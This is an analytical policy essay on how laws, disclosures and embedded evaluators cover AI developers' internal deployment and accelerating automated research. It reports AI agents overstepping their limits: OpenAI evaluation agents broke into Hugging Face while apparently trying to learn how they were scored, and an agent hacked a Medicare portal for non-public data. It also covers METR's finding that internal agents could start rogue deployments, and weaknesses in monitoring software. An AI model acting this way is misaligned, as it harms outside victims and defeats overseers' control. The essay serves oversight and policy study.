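Kwon and Casper examined how four legal frameworks from 2025 treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. All four borrow from product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it. Kwon and Casper found the same three gaps in each framework.

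California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. Both laws also require large developers to manage the risks of internal use, and to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether the word refers to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it would enforce this by forbidding release, which would not deter a company that wants to keep its model private.

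Assessments also go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February by training it on internal data and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. Both states require a summary every three months and let the developer decide which changes in between count as substantial.

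If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, a model's entire period of internal-only use could fall within the three months between summaries. Staff could start using it the day after one summary, and the company could release it a month before the next. The interval can also be longer, because the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, if the state agrees.

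The third gap is unequal information. A regulator usually decides whether a law covers a company and then demands its documents. With internal models, the regulator may need those documents to find out that the law applies. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, but the register lists companies, not the models they use. Officials in both states receive summaries without the underlying test data, so they can't easily check what a company tells them.

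Only employees can question an internal model, whereas a released model can also be questioned by the public. Stix and colleagues mention press reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, that xAI's Grok 3 once had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Because Grok 3 had been released, people outside xAI could question it and notice that something was odd.

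The main change since Kwon and Casper wrote is the Illinois law. It requires developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that developers must also send summaries of internal risks to the state every three months. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table updates Kwon and Casper's comparison.

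| Law or bill | Treatment of internal use | Updates | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covers it, but leaves "extensively" undefined | Every three months; the developer judges changes in between | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
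| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework must cover it | Every three months, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably covers much of it, but no court has decided | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgement | A general safety framework and serious incident reports; detailed reports for models on the market |
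| Senate risk evaluation bill (not law) | Duties apply, but enforcement depends on release | Yearly, to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

Illinois's audits are the first real remedy for unverified summaries. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must report on the developer's internal controls and any material failure to comply, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A yearly audit will still come too late for most decisions about a particular model, but it could discourage a company from misleading the state, because someone with access to its records will eventually compare them with what it reported.

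Incident reports also leave out a good deal. Under New York's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly took permissions it should not have had would probably not qualify if it injured nobody. The California State Assembly's list of changes to SB 53 shows that lawmakers deliberately limited some types of incident to those that result in harm. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

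The public will see even less than officials do. New York exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, California must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the state legislature requires the information to be anonymised and combined. The report may help researchers see trends, but it won't identify which companies had problems.

### "Own use" in Europe

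The EU could have the broadest coverage of internal deployment, depending on how courts read a few phrases. The AI Act applies when a developer puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report, argues that this covers a developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent, even if it built the agent elsewhere.

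The argument needs another step for general-purpose models, because the Act's duties for them begin when a developer places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent would normally meet this description, because it is a model with tools, permissions and computing attached. If courts agree, developers might also owe the detailed model reports that are due when a model goes on the market, which Kwon and Casper say are missing for internal models.

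The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research to improve a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a deliberately flawed model that researchers train to study deception, but not an agent that fixes weaknesses in current models or makes training use chips more efficiently. The boundary is hard to apply because a result from pure research may end up in the next commercial model.

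A more serious difficulty is that Recital 97 also excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could say that automated research is such a process, but a regulator could reply that research which produces the next product is essential to providing it. The regulator seems to have the better argument for a model that helps train its successor, and a weaker one for a model that drafts office memos. The Act also probably does not apply before release if a company uses a model only in California and none of its output reaches Europe. Pistillo himself calls the coverage of internal deployment an open question.

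### What developers could disclose

Even a law that clearly covers internal use has to specify what companies should report. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They ask, for example, how long models work without human steering, which uses the company prohibits, and how much of its internal computing goes to models that outsiders can't use. They would give priority to four questions:

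- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review may be the most valuable, because a fall in the share of changes that people review would show that they were giving up control over the successor before it existed. The answer needs to be detailed, since a company could report that experts reviewed every change even if they spent only ten seconds on each.

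Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. The second condition matters more, since a model can go from first use by staff to release within 90 days. But it relies on companies to recognise a significant change and report it promptly, and a company that often changes how it uses its models may rush the reports.

Disclosure has drawbacks. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help a hacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Competitors could learn from news of a training run what is coming months before release. If a company revealed that it had moved most of its computing to internal research, rivals might do the same, which would speed up the race. Companies may also look less carefully for problems if they have to publish what they find. METR acknowledged in 2025 that keeping a model's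 existence secret gives the model some protection.

Charnock and colleagues would address most of these drawbacks by having companies publish a general summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. This is a reasonable compromise for security and trade secrets, but a developer with weak safeguards still has good reason to hide them from regulators, and an outsider without access to the company's systems can't easily tell whether a report is accurate.

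### What outsiders can already tell

Outsiders still have some information. Employees sometimes talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did. System cards describe how staff used a model before release, and Anthropic has reported that its staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Job advertisements show which teams are growing, and Epoch AI can estimate a company's computing power from public information. Internal documents also leak, such as the 2025 memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the final race to AGI was under way.

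This information is enough for a government to know that companies have strong unreleased models and are using them for research, so a government that fails to prepare can't blame secrecy alone. The information is much less useful for a particular decision, because it rarely shows which permissions a model has this week, and most of it arrives when a company or an employee chooses to share it. California's investigators, for example, learned of about three times as many incidents at OpenAI as the company had made public.

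A better objection to strict rules is that much internal use is harmless, and some of it makes release safer. A model that answers questions for the legal department poses little risk of catastrophe. Employees are also better first users than the public, since the company knows who they are and can record what they do. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for holding back Voice Engine while it worked on safeguards. Requiring companies to get permission for every internal test might lead them to test less or release models sooner.

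Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Most office use would be exempt, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. Regulators could instead set a limit on the total computing a company uses to run an internal model. That would be easier to verify, though it could cover a large harmless project and exclude a small dangerous one. Regulators could combine the two by using computing records to decide which companies to question about what their models are allowed to do.

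## What outsiders have seen inside AI developers

Outsiders got a look inside frontier developers several times during 2026, so internal deployment isn't completely invisible. Some of these outsiders were evaluators whom the companies had let in. Others learned of internal work when an AI agent left its developer's systems and entered theirs. But the developers largely decided what the invited evaluators could see and publish, and the outsiders whom agents attacked had no say over what the developer did next.

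### Four companies share their internal models

The broadest look so far is *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an evaluation organisation. It covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. This covers much of what Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose.

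METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it able to withstand a serious effort to shut it down.

The companies kept considerable control over what the public learned. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without notice. No company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for information only.

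Any company could also drop out without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether xAI, for example, declined to take part, left partway through, or was never invited. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It challenged relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

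The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed. In between, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the reassuring half of its conclusion was already becoming outdated when the public first read it. The companies received their private reports earlier and could act on them, but officials had no right to those reports because METR's agreements were with the companies.

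According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. METR thinks current models would find these weaknesses very hard to exploit. An outsider could hardly have learned of them from a written summary. But a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the arrangement, and nothing would have obliged the company to agree to it.

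### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, usually with much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

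Even an unused veto makes the published reviews harder to interpret. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have heard of it, so the published reviews could be more favorable than the full set.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public, though. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research and called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model Claude Opus 4.6, but the sample was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its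 own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. That effect is real but limited to a document. By the time the review came out, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, for more than two months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face's platform, though Hugging Face had not been asked to help with the test. The test would normally have stayed private, but the break-in made it a security problem for Hugging Face.

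METR investigated soon afterward and in August published a brief independent account of how the agents had behaved. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. METR must have relied on OpenAI's records for much of this, because Hugging Face could see only what reached its servers, not what the agents were thinking.

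The attack also drew attention in Congress. On 15 September, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a briefing on incidents in which developers had lost control of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) lists OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Anthropic among those who met the committee. California sued OpenAI in November.

A published investigation followed the break-in within two months, and a congressional briefing in less than three. People also acted on what they learned. Amodei cited the attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow the frontier, and it was probably one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing the training of its most capable models. This is a strong argument against the view that internal work is too well hidden for outsiders to influence.

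But this evaluation came to light after the agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. When an agent misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to complain. During the attack, Hugging Face could at best have kept the agents out, and only OpenAI could have switched them off.

### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, seems not to have noticed.

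Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The main dates, in Australian time, are these:

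- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal. (It was still 18 June in California, which is the date some reports give.)
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion, after a review that covered billions of runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
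- **15 September:** They confirm that the flaw exists.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the intrusion, nine days after the email.

The email came 83 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done, then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, says OpenAI attributed the second delay to wanting to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its wish to get the facts right is understandable, but Australia gained little detail from the extra month. The email was only five paragraphs long, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Earlier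 in September, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman, who by Marles's account did not mention the matter.

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) covers the government's anger at the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response and for the intrusions, which had reached several government websites. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal controls on agents.

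A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the intrusion, the time that New York's law will allow for reporting critical incidents, the agency would have heard by 15 August. That is 26 days sooner than it did, but still 57 days after the intrusion. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing what its agent had done. New York's deadline also applies to reports to the state, not to victims.

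Australia was slow as well. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. The government also took nine days to pass the warning to its own AI safety institute. With delays like these, it would have trouble using even a prompt warning.

The damage seems to have been small, since OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Once Services Australia knew of the incident, it could repair its own portal, but it had no control over the agents' permissions in California. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

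### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI in June might have noticed the intrusion before August. This is the main attraction of embedded evaluators, who would have access like an employee's and whom Amodei wants the law to require. In September, he called on every frontier company to host a team of them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The White House Accord, which six companies signed later that month, also provides for outside auditors or evaluators, but doesn't require them to work inside the company.

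According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive internal access to Anthropic by 15 October. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

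Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as commercially sensitive facts about computing or training. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, though METR was free to say so. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which they might not if a company had vetoed the whole document, but they still have to take METR's word for what that evidence implies.

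GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, describes the choices a company and its evaluators have to make. It recommends that the first assessments cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it secures them and limits their permissions, and how well aligned its models are. Agent security and permissions matter most for a gradual takeoff, because permissions are the decisions outsiders find hardest to see.

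GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous. METR's work for the Frontier Risk Report covered a single month, and an assessment that ends on 16 March cannot cover a permission an engineer grants the next day. A permanent team could have followed Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview as it happened.

GovAI asks for detailed public reports at least once a quarter, which would keep the public much better informed. Urgent warnings need a faster route, so GovAI also recommends clear escalation mechanisms that determine whom an evaluator can alert and what happens next.

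Apollo Research has a related proposal for training runs, in which an outside reviewer would read a developer's sensitive records and publish only the conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. Detecting scheming takes different skills from building a product, and an outside team could develop them by working with several companies, although developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. Apollo says the proposal works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.

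GovAI's detailed reports and Apollo's bare conclusions suit different readers. A rival developer could learn too much from a detailed report, while a legislator who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the reviewer asked the right questions. A developer could give the full report to a government agency and publish a shorter one, but this works only if the agency has the expertise to understand it.

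### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair objection to much of the enthusiasm for embedding evaluators at AI developers. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a login there and still learn little that would persuade anyone else.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, gave some practical reasons at a conference in October. Reviewers need expertise that fits the system they are assessing. Results are hard to compare if each reviewer uses a different method, and repeating a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators may also test the wrong thing. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and instructions, and a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tested only the model could therefore pass a system that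 was much more capable when the company's staff used it. Embedded evaluators can see which harness the staff use, but Solaiman says testing a complete agent is still expensive.

Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence standard for financial auditors. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

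The point about authority is correct. The doubts about independence are reasonable, but METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of them. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which addresses one obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs access, and it has said that its relationships with companies affected what it published.

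### Stopping what an evaluator sees

Suppose a METR employee embedded at Anthropic notices that a new model can change the training code for its successor without human review. She can tell the engineers, who may not have realised and may fix it the same day. Telling engineers about such problems could easily be the most useful thing embedded evaluators do, because most people at a developer don't want an accident either.

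If the engineers disagree with her, she can go to senior managers. If the managers also disagree, METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic may redact the details of its training code as commercially sensitive. Meanwhile, the model can keep working on its successor. Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. The group says that no meaningful regulation yet halts or constrains a model because of an evaluation. Europe's power to recall a model is a partial exception, but it would be hard to use against one that never leaves the company.

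Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a practice and can remove its executives, whereas METR is there at the developer's invitation. Even regulators with legal authority don't always use it. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

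The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by putting government evaluators inside developers and letting the Commerce Secretary block a release. Anthropic has set a 15 December target for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Such a proposal could require a company to suspend a new permission for, say, three days if an evaluator objected to it in writing, while an official decided whether to extend the suspension. Most objections would probably end in a quick fix or a polite disagreement, and the company would lose three days of one model's work on one task.

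## Whether automated AI research leaves outsiders time to act

A three-day suspension gives an official time to think only if little changes in those three days. Reporting deadlines and notice periods depend on the same assumption. Automated AI research could weaken outsiders' control in two ways. Progress could become so fast that by the time a regulator responds to one model, the developer has built a much stronger one. A developer could also need far fewer people, leaving fewer employees who could object, refuse to do the work, or report it.

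AI research can speed up without developers becoming less dependent on their staff, and the reverse is also possible. A company whose researchers all work twice as fast still depends on them, while one that replaced most of them with agents that were no faster would gain little speed but lose most of the people who could stop it. As of December 2026, the evidence for faster progress is much stronger than the evidence that developers can do without their staff.

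### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about the speed-up comes from the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

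METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anyone who followed only product launches could easily have missed the acceleration. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise normal progress. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Well-informed people also underestimated the change. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

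The figure of 1.9 is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from other analyses of the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The later rise would also look larger if progress at Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025. The benchmarks consist mainly of well-specified tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended research. Most of METR's team still settled on "about twice as fast", partly because of evidence that the public can't see.

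METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on how much AI contributed.

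Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are missing too. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

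Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check might have shown whether safety work was keeping pace with the acceleration.

Anthropic's explanation is believable, since a rival could probably use a list of what is holding the company back. But a government would need the same list to judge how much time it has to act. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If Congress kept the documents confidential, legislators could read them without revealing them to other developers.

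### Who decides that a threshold is crossed

In Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold that the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The words "expects" and "plausible" leave a great deal to judgement. The measurement can't settle the matter either, because the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values both below and above two.

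People with access to similar evidence disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. The company's public report in August described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its companion review of the August report, METR judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the doubling threshold. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has crossed it.

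Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide the company's official position. The officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote after the assessment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold. If the models of 15 July had already crossed it, the announcement came 118 days late. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 118 days as it used to make in about 224.

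I see no sign of bad faith in this delay, since the evidence really was ambiguous.

A threshold gives outsiders little warning if the company that must respond to it also decides when it applies. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Davidson proposed a stricter rule. Developers would watch for early signs that AI is speeding up their progress, and pause when they see them unless protective measures are already in place. Anthropic's threshold does not require a pause, so announcing late that it applied did less damage to the company's credibility, and less harm to outsiders, than it would have under Davidson's rule.

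### Google DeepMind's account

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment.

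Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since the earlier statement, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives its developers. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because no outside team has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's.

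The steady index is evidence against an industry-wide acceleration. The 88% figure is weaker evidence, because it measures how often people are involved, not how long they take. If an engineer used to spend five hours on each change and now spends 30 minutes directing an agent, a human still contributes to every change, but the engineer gets through ten times as many. The figure is better evidence that the company could not manage without its engineers in October.

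### How much progress fits into a delay

A developer's progress during a delay, measured in days at the old pace, equals the length of the delay multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1.9 times, a developer makes 171 days of progress in a 90-day gap between reports. The table gives the same calculation for other delays and for a fivefold speed-up, which nobody has yet measured.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Progress at 1.9 times | Progress at 5 times |
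|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 5.7 days | 15 days |
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary wait before a new model helps with research | 26.6 days | 70 days |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 28.5 days | 75 days |
| 30 days | Government access before release under Executive Order 14409 | 57 days | 150 days |
| 60 days | Shorter form of Amodei's proposed speed limit | 114 days | 300 days |
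| 90 days | Quarterly summaries of internal risks; longer form of the speed limit | 171 days | 450 days |

Incident deadlines remain fairly useful as research speeds up. Even at five times the old pace, a 72-hour report would arrive after what used to be about two weeks' worth of progress. Quarterly summaries lose much more of their usefulness. To keep them as current as a 90-day summary used to be, a state would need one every 47 days at the current speed-up and every 18 days at a fivefold one.

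A regulator most needs a report on a model to arrive before the next model does. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 180 days. At 1.9 times the old pace, it takes about 95 days, so a report that arrives on day 90 comes just before the successor. At five times the old pace, it takes 36 days, and the same report describes a model the developer has already replaced twice.

These calculations assume that the speed-up stays constant during the delay. If it rose steadily from 1.9 to 5 over 90 days, the developer would make about 310 days of progress instead of 171. The calculations also assume that benchmark progress is a fair guide to progress on the abilities that matter for safety, and that Anthropic's figure applies to whichever company is under review. At the speed-up of 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models, the developer would make only 126 days of progress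 in 90 days.

These calculations also count only from when the legal time limit starts to run, which can be long after the event. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done to Australia's Medicare portal, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

The multiplication probably overstates the problem for the two waiting periods, 14 days and 60 to 90 days. A wait keeps the newest model out of research, so the developer continues at the speed its older models allow. Outsiders can also act during a wait, whereas during a reporting gap they don't know there is anything to act on. Officials could also work faster by using AI to read logs and run tests. Halving the time a review takes would cancel out the current speed-up for that review, but it would not make a court hearing or a vote in Congress any quicker.

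### What still slows the loop

People who expect outsiders to have enough time usually argue that AI can't speed up everything research needs. Agents can write code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips, and a large training run can take months. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop the center held in July 2025, where some experts saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop nevertheless concluded that automated research could be a major strategic surprise and deserved preparation.

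Measures of individual productivity tend to exaggerate the effect on a company. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested several reasons: AI code may be more verbose, some of it does jobs nobody would have bothered with before, and researchers may write some of it for fun. METR still thought it likely that AI was making researchers more than twice as fast, though Anthropic put the speed-up in its research as a whole well below twofold.

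Self-reports are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant by its earlier fourfold estimate. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which the post considers very unlikely. In informal polls in October, staff put the multiplier for their best internal model at about 12.

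Cotra calculates that a very large gain in researchers' productivity can produce a modest gain in a company's overall rate of progress. Suppose that better methods and growth in training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, better methods have to contribute three. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, because output grows only with the square root of labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

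The same arithmetic suggests that a fivefold speed-up is much harder to reach than a twofold one. Total progress would have to reach ten units a year, nine of them from better methods, which would take 81 times the original labour. That is nine times the labour needed for a twofold speed-up, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So compute is a significant constraint, and the last column of the table is not a near-term forecast.

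Forethought, a research organisation, found that limited compute and months-long training runs would slow progress but might not prevent an explosive feedback loop. Developers might get around both limits, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly METR was able to investigate.

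Outsiders can count on scarce chips to slow a company in a race, but they can't count on human review, because the developer can stop reviewing whenever it likes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people slow the work down if they check everything the AI does, but hand the AI the power to take over if they stop checking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) predicts that competition will push companies towards delegating most of their software research to agents.

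### Fewer people who can refuse

Even if progress stayed slow, automation could remove one of the main checks inside a developer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power.

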